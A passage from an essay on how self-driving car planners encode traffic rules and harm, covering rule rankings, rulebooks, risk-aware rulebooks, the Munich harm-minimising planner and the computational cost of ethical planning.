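This fails when violations come in every size, because whatever the penalty per metre, the car will make a small enough crossing to avoid a wait. Suppose the penalty is 1,001 points per metre over the line, and the van leaves a gap one centimetre too narrow. Crossing by a centimetre adds about 10 points, which is less than the penalty for an 11-second wait, so the car will cross. A penalty of 100,100 points per metre would prevent that, but the car would still cross by a millimetre to save two minutes.

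The economist Gérard Debreu showed in *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954) that no formula that gives each option a single number can reproduce a lexicographic order on two continuous quantities. To see why, suppose such a score did exist, with lower scores better. For each distance over the line, the score with a 1,000-second wait must be higher than the score with no wait, so there is a gap between them. The gaps for different distances can't overlap, because a smaller crossing with a 1,000-second wait must still score better than a larger crossing with no wait. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each distance would have its own fraction. But mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a list and can't do this for all the distances between 0 and 1 metre, so there aren't enough fractions and the score can't exist.

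A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real planner. A large enough weight on the higher rule would reproduce the ranking, but it would have to make even the smallest difference the computer can store on that rule outweigh any difference on the lower one. Weights that far apart cause the erratic steering that Gerdes and Thornton warned about. Halder and colleagues point out that a strict ranking also lets a negligible difference on the higher rule override a large difference on the lower one. If one trajectory has penalties of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower, and another has 3.006 and 2, the ranking picks the first.

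### Rounding the violations

Halder and colleagues solve both problems by rounding. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which extends the temporal logic of "always" and "until" by giving each formula a number. The number is positive if the car's trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. For "always stay in the lane", the standard number is the car's smallest margin from the lane edge, which is negative if the car crosses the edge. This number is the same for a car that leaves the lane and comes back as for one that goes equally far out and stays there, so they add a term for how long the violation lasts.

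They then sort each violation into a few steps, with 0 for full compliance, and combine the steps into one score. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions (1 step of violation), make progress (6 steps) and stay in the lane (3 steps). The score is 32 × collision + 4 × lost progress + lane violation.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lost progress | Lane violation | Score |
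|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, makes the most progress, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Breaking the two lower rules as badly as possible adds 4 × 6 + 3 = 27 points, fewer than the 32 points for a collision. This is the same method as the 1,000-point penalty, with the lower violations capped and the higher ones counted in whole steps.

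Rounding also changes which trajectory the car chooses. With an exact ranking, it would choose the third, which makes slightly more progress than the others, because progress outranks staying in the lane. Rounding puts the first three in the same progress step, so the car chooses between them using the lane rule and returns to its lane. That is clearly the better drive, but it depends on how much lost progress an engineer has decided to ignore. Halder and colleagues suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h might count as the same violation, while 10 km/h would be much worse.

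Researchers tested a planner that uses a single score for 12 ranked rules on 1,750 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of benchmark problems. The usual method for a strict ranking solves a separate problem for each rule, in order, while holding the earlier results fixed. In the researchers' implementation, this method discarded every sampled trajectory that fell short of those results, and it found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. In the rest, the two methods produced almost equally good trajectories, but the usual method took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the single score.

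At 20 m/s, a car travels about 8 metres in 0.38 seconds. The test ran on a workstation processor, with a planning horizon of only three seconds and everyone else assumed to keep a constant velocity. Halder and colleagues report that computing time grows in proportion to the planning horizon, so a ten-second plan would take well over a second on the same machine.

Halder and colleagues don't intend the planner that ranks the rules for normal driving. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule, and a second program may try to repair one that doesn't. The ranking planner takes over only if both fail. Because the resulting manoeuvre breaks a rule on purpose, Halder and colleagues want a remote safety operator or an automatic check to approve it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

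The order of the rules also changed between the example and the test. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, making progress ranks above staying in the lane. In the test's 12-rule list, staying in the lane ranks sixth and keeping to schedule ranks last, so a car that strictly followed this list would wait behind the same vehicle indefinitely.

### Rulebooks

A designer may not be able to defend a complete ranking of the rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a way to leave part of the ranking open, and used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order that can be incomplete, and each rule has a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks it. One rule can outrank another, two can have equal rank, or the designers can leave two unranked relative to each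 other. Wongpiromsarn (2026) gives an example of each in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*. Avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable part of the road might rank equally with respecting the lane's direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals might have no ranking between them.

Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B does, there is a higher-ranked rule that A breaks less badly. Suppose one trajectory damages a fence, another hits a dog, and a third does both. The third is worse than either of the others. If the rulebook doesn't rank property against animals, neither of the first two is better than the other, and both count as optimal because no trajectory is better.

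The car still has to do one or the other. The usual method is to extend the rulebook to a complete ranking that contradicts none of its existing priorities. This is mathematically sound, because a trajectory that is best under the complete ranking is also optimal under the original rulebook. But someone, perhaps a programmer who needed the software to run, has now ranked the dog and the fence. A regulator or a company can leave the rulebook incomplete to record that it has no settled view, but the car will still act on one. Manas and colleagues describe a version that avoids the problem by sorting rules into classes and ranking every class, which requires the designers to make those decisions openly.

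The right order may also depend on where the car is. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark, sorts rules into groups, which users can reorder for different settings, and describes its own orders only as baselines. It also includes a program that swaps the priorities of groups to fit people's stated preferences between trajectories.

You can tell little about a car's behaviour from even a complete ordering of its rules unless you also know how each rule is measured. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with their thresholds. "Yield to priority" depends on a rough test of how close cross-traffic is and how fast it is moving, and it shares a priority level with limits on jerk and sideways acceleration. The rules on turn signals and lane selection are advisory, and the software never counts them as broken. Two further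 rules measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive, which neither law nor safety requires.

### Ranking risks

The original rulebooks compare outcomes once everyone's movements are known, but a planner has to choose using forecasts. Wongpiromsarn opens with the example of a highway where the limit is 65 mph and most people drive at 80. Obeying the limit and matching the traffic could each increase the risk of a crash, so giving collision avoidance top priority isn't enough to determine how fast the car should go.

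Wongpiromsarn's solution attaches a risk measure and a threshold to each rule. The measure turns the range of possible violations into one number, such as the average or the worst case. Any risk at or below the threshold counts as zero, so the car can choose using lower-ranked rules. On the highway, if the collision risk is acceptable at both speeds, the car follows whichever rule ranks higher, the speed limit or the flow of traffic. If the risk is acceptable only at 80, the car drives at 80 and breaks the speed limit.

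In the worked example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step out, and some are more likely to if the car slows, because they think it is letting them cross. The top rule is to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and a violation is measured by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes next, then traffic flow and passenger comfort, with no ranking between those two.

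| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | Average violation of the top rule | Worst case | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Hold speed, move 1 m sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently is worse than holding speed on average because it makes a collision ten times as likely, but better in the worst case because the impact is slower. If the designers accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, holding speed is best. If they accept only a smaller chance, the choice between braking hard and moving sideways depends on whether they tolerate a metre's deviation from the lane. If they don't tolerate that, and they judge the top rule by its worst case with a threshold of 200, slowing gently is best. That threshold means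 accepting an impact with a pedestrian at 48 km/h but not at 54 km/h.

So the same four rules in the same order can lead to any of the four trajectories. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for everyone, and values the method because it makes the reasons for a choice explicit. It does, but the ranking is misleading about how much the designers have settled, because "Never hit a pedestrian" ranks first in every version, including the one in which the car drives past at full speed.

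The sideways move looks harmless only because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn based the example on a crash in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen onto the road.

A second paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), adds an algorithm for choosing a motion. The algorithm divides the possible motions into regions and calculates limits on the risk within each. It discards regions that can't contain the best motion under the first rule, then applies the next rule to the regions that remain. If it runs out of time, it returns the best motion found so far and a limit on how far that motion could be from the best under each rule.

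The test was a simulated merge between two vehicles on a highway. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid a collision, not make the driver behind brake too hard, keep a three-second gap to each vehicle, and keep the ride comfortable. For the first three, risk was the average over the worst 5% or 10% of 200 simulated reactions by the other drivers, some of whom didn't react at all. The first candidate motion made the rear driver brake too hard. Within 22 milliseconds, the algorithm found one that broke only the comfort rule.

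The algorithm took about 50 milliseconds in total, excluding the time needed to simulate the other drivers. Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to estimate the risks in practice, and notes that the guarantees don't yet allow for errors in such estimates. The threshold for the gap rule allowed a shortfall of two seconds, so the car could satisfy the "three-second" rule with a gap of about one second.

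### Restating rules as consequences

Soft constraints turn a rule into a penalty, and Halder and colleagues turn a whole ranking into a single score. Philosophers call a more general version of this move consequentialising. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), argued that a consequentialist theory can match the verdicts of theories that seem opposed to it. The method is to count the act itself as part of its outcome and rank outcomes so that the acts the original theory permits always have the best ones.

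A rule might forbid killing one person even to stop others from killing five. To match that rule, a ranking of outcomes must count my killing one person as worse than other people killing five. The ranking has to differ from person to person, because each of us must rank our own killing below other people's. Portmore thinks this is more than relabelling, because it keeps the attractive idea that bringing about the best available outcome can't be wrong, while avoiding the verdicts that make many people reject consequentialism.

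If every rule can be restated in this way, a rule-based car just minimises an unusual kind of harm. Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some theories can't be restated, given a reasonably strict definition of consequentialism. On his definition, a consequentialist theory must give everyone the same ranking of outcomes, it must never imply that every available act is wrong, and its verdicts in different situations must, roughly, fit together as choices from one ranking.

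The first condition excludes Gerdes and Thornton's collision rules, which give the car no duty to prevent a crash between two other vehicles. A ranking shared by everyone would count all three vehicles' collisions equally, and could require the car to cause one crash to prevent two. Dreier and Portmore can reply that rankings may differ between agents, so the dispute here is partly about how broadly to define "consequentialism".

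Brown's second condition closely resembles infeasibility. In a moral dilemma, every available act is wrong, just as in an infeasible problem every trajectory breaks a constraint. A theory that permits any act with the best outcome can't imply that every act is wrong when the options are finite, because at least one option is at least as good as all the others. Soft constraints remove the dilemma in the same way, because the planner returns a best trajectory whether it is entirely acceptable or only the least bad. Halder and colleagues partly restore this distinction by requiring separate approval for a manoeuvre that breaks a rule.

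Consequentialising a moral theory requires only a ranking of outcomes, while a cost function assigns each outcome a number. A theory with strict priorities could therefore count as consequentialist even though, by Debreu's result, no cost function represents it exactly.

For the people building a car, the important difference between the two designs is what the numbers stand for. The planner can work out from a map and its own trajectory that the car will cross a line, even if a philosopher calls the crossing a bad consequence, but it can't work out in the same way how badly a crash would injure someone. The 32 points for a collision in Halder and colleagues' example aren't an estimate of how bad collisions are. If the engineers divided lost progress into 15 steps instead of 6, the same method would raise the figure to 64 without anyone changing their mind about collisions. In a harm-minimising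 design, doubling the penalty for a collision would be a claim about the harm to the people in it, and the designers would need evidence for that claim.

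## Choosing the motion with the least expected harm

A harm-minimising planner must estimate, for everyone its car might hit, how likely a collision is and how badly it would hurt them. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, which engineers call risk. On a scale from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst injury, a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 and a 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 1 both give a risk of 0.05.

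*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an open-source planner from the Technical University of Munich that estimates these risks for every nearby road user and is designed to distribute them fairly.

### Estimating a collision that hasn't happened

Prediction software can't predict exactly where a cyclist will be in two seconds, so it assigns a probability to each possible position. The chance of a collision at that moment is the total probability of the positions where the bicycle would overlap with the car. The Munich planner uses a neural network to make these predictions. The planner accounts only for uncertainty about where other people will go, not for errors in detecting them or in controlling the car.

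Calculating the overlap for two rectangular vehicles is slow, so Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, cover each vehicle with a row of circles. The circles stick out slightly beyond the bodywork, so the method tends to overestimate the chance of a collision. The circles also show which part of one vehicle would hit which part of the other. Three circles per vehicle give nine combinations, each of which can have its own severity. In a test with one car driving into the side of another, the estimated risk was highest for a hit on the driver's door, 12% lower at the front and 43% lower at the rear. These differences reflect weights that the researchers chose to demonstrate the method. Each estimate took less than half a millisecond.

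Some shortcuts in calculating risk hide danger. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) calculate the probability of a collision only if the car's planned path overlaps the other road user's most likely path. A trajectory that should miss a cyclist by ten centimetres therefore gets a risk of zero, even though a small wobble would close the gap.

For severity, the Munich planner first calculates *u*, the speed at which road users *A* and *B* would meet. From this it estimates how much the collision would change *A*'s speed, and it turns that change into a harm between 0 and 1:

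$$u^2 = v_B^2 - 2\,v_B v_A \cos\alpha + v_A^2 \qquad\quad \Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,u}{m_A + m_B} \qquad\quad H_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v_A - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The masses are *m*, the speeds are *v*, and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. In the second formula, the lighter party receives the larger share of *u*. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a cyclist who is crossing at right angles at 5 m/s and weighs 100 kg with the bicycle. Their relative speed is 11.2 m/s. The cyclist's velocity changes by 10.5 m/s and the car's by 0.7 m/s.

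The third formula is an S-shaped curve whose constants *c* set how steeply harm rises and how much it depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to an American crash database, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Harm is roughly the probability of a serious injury or worse. The team chose not to rank death against a lifelong disability, so a death and an equally likely serious injury count the same.

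*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injuries in automated-vehicle crashes, gives some support for using these inputs. Among the types of crash partner, pedestrians and cyclists most increased the model's predicted likelihood of a minor injury, while more serious injuries were linked more to speed.

Pickering and Burnham, whose utilitarian car chose between a barrier and pedestrians, estimated severity for a pedestrian from impact speed and for the car's occupants from how far its front would crumple. The front could crumple by at most 0.59 metres without intruding on the passengers. They then had to decide how many centimetres of crumpling are as bad as a given impact speed. The Munich planner avoids that particular conversion because it estimates the same kind of injury for everyone.

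### From a list of risks to a choice

The Munich planner generates many trajectories and calculates the risk to each road user at every moment along each one. For each trajectory, it keeps only the highest risk to each road user. It then sorts the trajectories into four validity levels and keeps only those in the best level available. It gives each remaining trajectory a penalty score, and the car follows the one with the lowest score.

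In ordinary driving, the cost function adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

*J_B* is the average risk across all road users, so minimising it minimises the total risk. *J_E* is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which penalises unequal distributions. *J_M* is the greatest harm that anyone would suffer in a collision, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1. *J_R* is a discount for risks that people have brought on themselves. The weights *w* set how much each principle counts.

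Suppose a car must either brake in its lane or swerve, and its passengers are safe either way. Braking exposes one pedestrian to a 10% chance of a harm of 0.5, which is a risk of 0.05. Swerving exposes each of three cyclists to a 2.5% chance of a harm of 0.8, which is a risk of 0.02 per cyclist.

| What the planner minimises | Braking | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.05 | 0.06 | Brake |
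| Largest individual risk | 0.05 | 0.02 | Swerve |
| Average difference in risk between two people | 0.025 | 0.01 | Swerve |
| Greatest harm in a collision, whatever its probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | Brake |

Minimising the total risk narrowly favours braking. If the pedestrian's risk is really 0.07, swerving has the lower total, at 0.06. Minimising the largest individual risk favours swerving in both cases, because no cyclist faces a risk above 0.02.

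The total does not reflect who bears the risk. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review article on policy for self-driving cars, points out that a system could reduce crashes overall while shifting danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists. The equality and worst-off terms are meant to counter this.

The last row of the table is the Munich planner's worst-off term. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members, and they apply it to harm alone, ignoring probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a terrible injury then counts as much as a near-certain one. This term also tends to outweigh the others, because they include probabilities, which make them small. With equal weights and *γ* = 1, braking scores 0.54 in the example and swerving 0.83, where lower is better, almost entirely because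 of this term. Raising *γ* shrinks the term, but *γ* would have to reach about 20 before the planner swerved.

### Where the planner already follows rules

The discount for responsibility depends on traffic law. The planner calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies within the area a person could legally reach, that person bears no responsibility for it under the traffic rules. If they could get there only by breaking a rule, the planner subtracts a share of their risk from the total. Motor vehicles also always carry a small share of responsibility because their mass makes them dangerous. A driver who runs into the vehicle ahead is responsible for the collision. One purpose of the discount is to discourage people from relying on self-driving cars to stop and stepping in front of them.

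A small share of responsibility can change the planner's choice. If the pedestrian in the example faces a risk of 0.07 but is 20% responsible, the planner counts the risk as 0.056 and again chooses to brake. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the share to later research. They also acknowledge that a pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because someone is chasing them, and that the planner can't detect the difference.

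The formula for this discount in their preprint has a small slip that could matter, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount. With five road users, the formula as written would make risk to anyone more than one-fifth responsible lower the total that the planner minimises, so the planner could favour endangering them. According to the preprint, the planner should never do this, so a working version has to divide both the risk and the discount.

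Another rule limits the acceptable risk. In one of the Munich examples, a car could overtake some cyclists, but the risk would exceed the limit, so it stays behind them however much time it loses. The planner may choose a trajectory that breaks the limit only if no trajectory meets the requirements, and it then minimises risk and ignores comfort and progress. The limit can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that speed limits and rules on following distance already implicitly set an acceptable level of risk, but they don't propose a number.

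The planner compares motions by validity level first and uses the cost function only to choose among motions at the same level. When assessing harm, it ignores damage to property and people's age and sex. Ignoring age and sex also helps it comply with legal and ethical restrictions on weighing such features.

### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a "standard" planner, which ignored risk. They weighted all the principles they tested equally, but left out responsibility because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

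Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks for each group, since most risks were close to zero. The ethical and selfish planners put similar risks on their own cars, but the ethical one put much lower risks on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. This was expected, since the ethical planner was minimising those same estimates. The simulated crashes are a more independent test, and they showed a smaller advantage, with similar total harm to people outside the car for both planners. The researchers attribute the difference between the two results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

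The comparison also provides little evidence on whether rules or harm minimisation work better, because neither of the other planners was a serious rule-based design. A planner that kept RSS distances and yielded to pedestrians might have protected people outside the car just as well without estimating their injuries. According to a press release on Presseportal, the next tests would take place on the road, in a research car called EDGAR.

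### What the sensors leave out

Gerdes and Thornton warned that a harm estimate may need more information than the sensors supply. If the car can't reliably identify an object, they argue, there is little value in calculating in detail how a collision with it would turn out.

The Munich planner's harm model uses only inputs that a car can estimate: the type of road user and the masses, speeds, angle and area of impact. These leave out a great deal that affects injury. For example, they don't include how many people are in a vehicle, so a full minibus counts as one road user.

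A defender can add that most mistakes raise the total risk only slightly. In the example, the total-risk planner switches from braking to swerving when the pedestrian's risk passes 0.06. If the car estimates 0.05 and the truth is 0.07, it brakes when it should have swerved, and the total risk is 0.01 higher than if it had swerved. A small error can change the choice only when the options are nearly equal, so the total risk is then about the same either way. The choice still matters a great deal to the pedestrian, who faces a risk of 0.07 if the car brakes and none if it swerves.

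This defence works for random errors. If a model regularly underestimates injuries to pedestrians, every car that uses it will tend to steer towards them in close cases, and the mistakes will add up. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that any bias in the risk model carries over into the car's decisions. Their own crash data could have biased the planner against front-seat passengers, so they gave left-side and right-side impacts the same effect.

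Hölzer prefers a simpler approach: when a crash is imminent, cars brake by default instead of taking evasive action. The car then doesn't have to compare injuries. This default would still need an exception for cases where swerving endangers nobody, such as when the lane beside the car is empty.

### The rider with the helmet

Minimising harm can also penalise people for protecting themselves, and better information would make this problem worse. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm hits that one. Riders who knew this would have a reason not to wear a helmet. Gerdes and Thornton extend the example to cars that aim for the more crashworthy of two vehicles, which would take away the benefit of having paid for a safer one.

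One reply is that the car's calculation leaves out part of the harm. If its policy leads people to stop wearing helmets, the resulting deaths should count. But a car cannot work out that effect while choosing where to steer. Its designers would have to consider the effect in advance and program the car to ignore helmets, which would be rule consequentialism.

The Munich planner in effect does this, since its harm model has no input for helmets. This solves Goodall's case but not the general problem. The model still treats people in vehicles as better protected than cyclists, so other things being equal the car will hit another car rather than a bicycle. Most people would probably accept that, but many would object to hitting a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, although in both cases the car chooses whoever is less likely to be seriously injured. Because harm estimates alone can't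 distinguish the two cases, designers have to decide which kinds of protection the car may take into account on other grounds, such as fairness or the incentives their choice creates.

Mass raises the same question, though less obviously. If a 1,500 kg car hits another car at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the other car's speed changes by 6 m/s if it weighs 1,000 kg and by 4.3 m/s if it weighs 2,000 kg. A planner that minimised only harm to others would therefore hit the heavier car, which penalises people for buying one. If it protected only its own passengers, it would hit the lighter car, because their speed would then change by 4 m/s instead of 5.7 m/s.

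### Passengers and people outside the car

Gerdes and Thornton foresaw problems whether or not designers give a car's passengers priority. A car that minimises harm to everyone involved may injure its own passengers to spare others, and people may not want to buy it. If the car puts its passengers first, it may hit a pedestrian rather than another vehicle, because hitting a pedestrian would do its passengers little harm.

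*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys of Americans. In one survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval averaged 23%.

Respondents were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice them to save others. On a scale of 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it protected its passengers at all costs, but 19 if it would sacrifice the respondent and a family member to save more people. In another survey, respondents divided 100 points among different algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

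Most respondents opposed a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 if the government regulated its algorithm this way and 59 if it didn't. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law could delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. They also cautioned that the public debate was only beginning and these attitudes might change.

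The surveys described deaths that were certain, whereas a planner mostly shifts small risks. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) examined how much risk a car would have to take on in ordinary traffic by running 683 scenarios with three versions of a planner. The egoistic version minimised the risk to its own car, the altruistic version minimised the risk to everyone else, and the collective version gave both equal weight. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised its own car's risk by 7% to 9% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8% to 22%. The altruistic version did worst overall, because it put its own car in considerably more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

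Their definition of risk, unlike the Munich planner's, depends on whose point of view one takes. They argue that a car coming out of another driver's blind spot may be at little risk while that driver faces a good deal. Calculating this requires an estimate of how well other people can predict the car, and since few models of that exist, they set low, moderate and high values by hand. At a merge, their car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict it well and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. A driver's uncertainty affects the chance of an injury mainly through how the driver reacts, and in these simulations nobody reacted. Some of the measured benefit may therefore be less alarm rather than fewer injuries, though reducing alarm matters too.

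Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the Munich planner for treating risk as the same from both sides. The criticism is fair about what each side can predict, but the Munich harm model does estimate different injuries for each side, as in the example of the car and the cyclist above.

Li and Okhrin also report that considering others made the car itself safer, though their results were mixed. They trained one version of their planner on everyone's risk and another on only its own car's, each with an upper limit on the risk it could create. With the strictest limit, the average risk to the car was 0.029 for the first version and 0.041 for the second. With the loosest limit, the second version did better, at 0.025 against 0.031. These results show that protecting others needn't put the passengers at much greater risk, but not that it reliably makes them safer.

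Small shifts in risk are easier to accept than a planned sacrifice, partly because nobody can say in advance whom they will affect. But across a large fleet, some passengers will die because of these shifts who would have lived in a car that gave their safety more weight.

### Who chooses the weights

The Munich planner's four principles often favour different motions, and the choice then depends on how they are weighted. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention critics who argued that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in some situations. In the braking example, a planner using only total risk and equality would brake only if it gave total risk more than six times the weight of equality. There is no obvious reason to choose a ratio of seven over a ratio of five.

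Geisslinger and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights. They expect different countries, and perhaps different individuals, to want different ones, and they propose user studies and eventually a social consensus. Every way of driving trades risk against mobility, and they argue that stating the weights openly allows a public debate about how much risk people will accept.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks cars could do without weights, but a weight is still hard to judge once it is written down. Few people could say whether six is a reasonable ratio, or what raising *γ* from 2 to 3 would do. Even the designers may not notice what their numbers imply. In the reward that Li and Okhrin used to train their planner, the penalty is 15 points for leaving the road, 10 for hitting a vehicle, and 15 for hitting a pedestrian. The separate risk limit adds protection for the pedestrian,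 but few people would defend penalising those first and last outcomes equally. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) also sets its default weights by hand, at 0.7 for learned human preferences and 0.3 for basic safety.

The weights matter only when the principles favour different motions. If the pedestrian's risk is 0.07 instead of 0.05, total risk and equality both favour swerving, so no weighting of the two can change the result. Designers could therefore run a planner with a wide range of weights to find the situations in which the selected motion changes, since those are the ones that need a public decision.

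### Whether one cost function is enough

In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton concluded that encoding a car's ethics in a single, purely consequentialist cost function "seems infeasible". They cited the information it would need, the conflict between passengers and others, and side effects like the one with helmets. They suggested that in a mixed design, an automated taxi might give more weight to comfort and an automated ambulance might keep further from pedestrians.

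Later planners have solved part of this problem. A car can estimate everyone's risk from a few inputs in a fraction of a second, and including other people's risk needn't put the passengers in much more danger. But these results don't show that a single cost function is enough, because the planners that come closest to working also rely on rules. The Munich planner has its validity levels, its risk limit and its list of features to ignore, and Li and Okhrin's has a risk limit alongside its reward for ordinary driving.

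Li and Okhrin also tested what happens without the separate limit. They trained several versions on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested them on 75 new ones. One version added a penalty for risk to the reward, combining everything into a single score. The full system kept the limit separate and also replayed rare, dangerous moments more often during training. Except in the first row, the figures below are for versions that considered everyone's risk. For versions with a limit, the figures use the strictest one.

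| Version | Average risk to others | Average risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or limit for risk | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk as a penalty in a single score | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Separate limit, without the extra replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Separate limit, with the extra replay | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The single score cut the risk to others by more than half. The full system did much better, but the limit can't fully explain this, because without the extra replay the system did no better than the single score. The results also varied widely, and in the last row the spread was about as large as the average.

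These tests did not address much of Gerdes and Thornton's worry about information, because Li and Okhrin gave the car accurate data about its surroundings. To calculate risks during training, they predicted the movements of vehicles with a neural network, but for pedestrians and cyclists they used their actual paths with some random noise added. Their limit is also weaker than a constraint on a trajectory, because it applies to the risk that the car accumulates on average. A planner can meet it and still choose a very dangerous motion in a rare case.

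## How much computation and information each design needs

Stenseke (2023) argues in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that a machine can follow rules with little computation only under conditions that are very hard to meet. Many people who work on machine ethics assume that rules take less computation than consequences. A car can check almost instantly whether it is over a painted line, while working out what would follow from crossing the line could take a long calculation. Stenseke examines this assumption using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. He mentions some support for the assumption from a psychology experiment in which a second mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements.

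### How the number of plans grows

If the number of steps a method needs grows polynomially, it stays below a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does, each extra item multiplies it. With 10 items, *n*² is 100 and 2ⁿ is about 1,000. With 60 items, *n*² is 3,600, but 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need over 36 years to do that many. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time.

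Stenseke first makes the consequentialist's task as easy as possible by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the moral value of any action's outcome in one step. To find the best single action, the agent consults the oracle once per action and picks the action with the highest value, so the work grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Combinations of actions are much harder to evaluate, because the value of doing two things together may not equal the sum of their separate values. A car may be able to brake hard or steer hard safely, but skid if it does both at once. So the agent has to consider every combination. Four actions, such as braking, steering left, signalling and sounding the horn, give 15 combinations. Order can matter too, since a horn warns people only if it sounds before the car swerves. Counting each order as a separate plan raises the total to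 64.

| Actions available | Single actions | Plans of one or two actions, in order | Plans of any length, ignoring order | Plans of any length, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

These figures are for plans that use each action at most once. If plans are limited to two actions, the growth stays polynomial, so the combinatorial explosion comes from the length of the plans, not from judging them by their outcomes. The figures also leave out the computation needed to predict each plan's outcome, because the oracle supplies those predictions.

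### Judging a finished plan

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, compared several moral principles in one formal setting. They describe the agent's world with a finite list of variables, such as the position of a lever, each with a finite number of values. Every action has known effects, and outside events happen at fixed times. Whoever sets up the problem gives each action and each fact a moral value. A program receives a complete plan and checks whether a given principle permits it.

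The deontological principle permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative value. The program reads through the plan once, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the plan's length. The utilitarian principle requires the plan to end in a state at least as good as any other the agent could have reached, so the program must show that no better plan exists. The do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if it ends in a harm the agent could have avoided by skipping some of the plan's actions. A plan with 20 actions has about a million possible sets of actions to skip.

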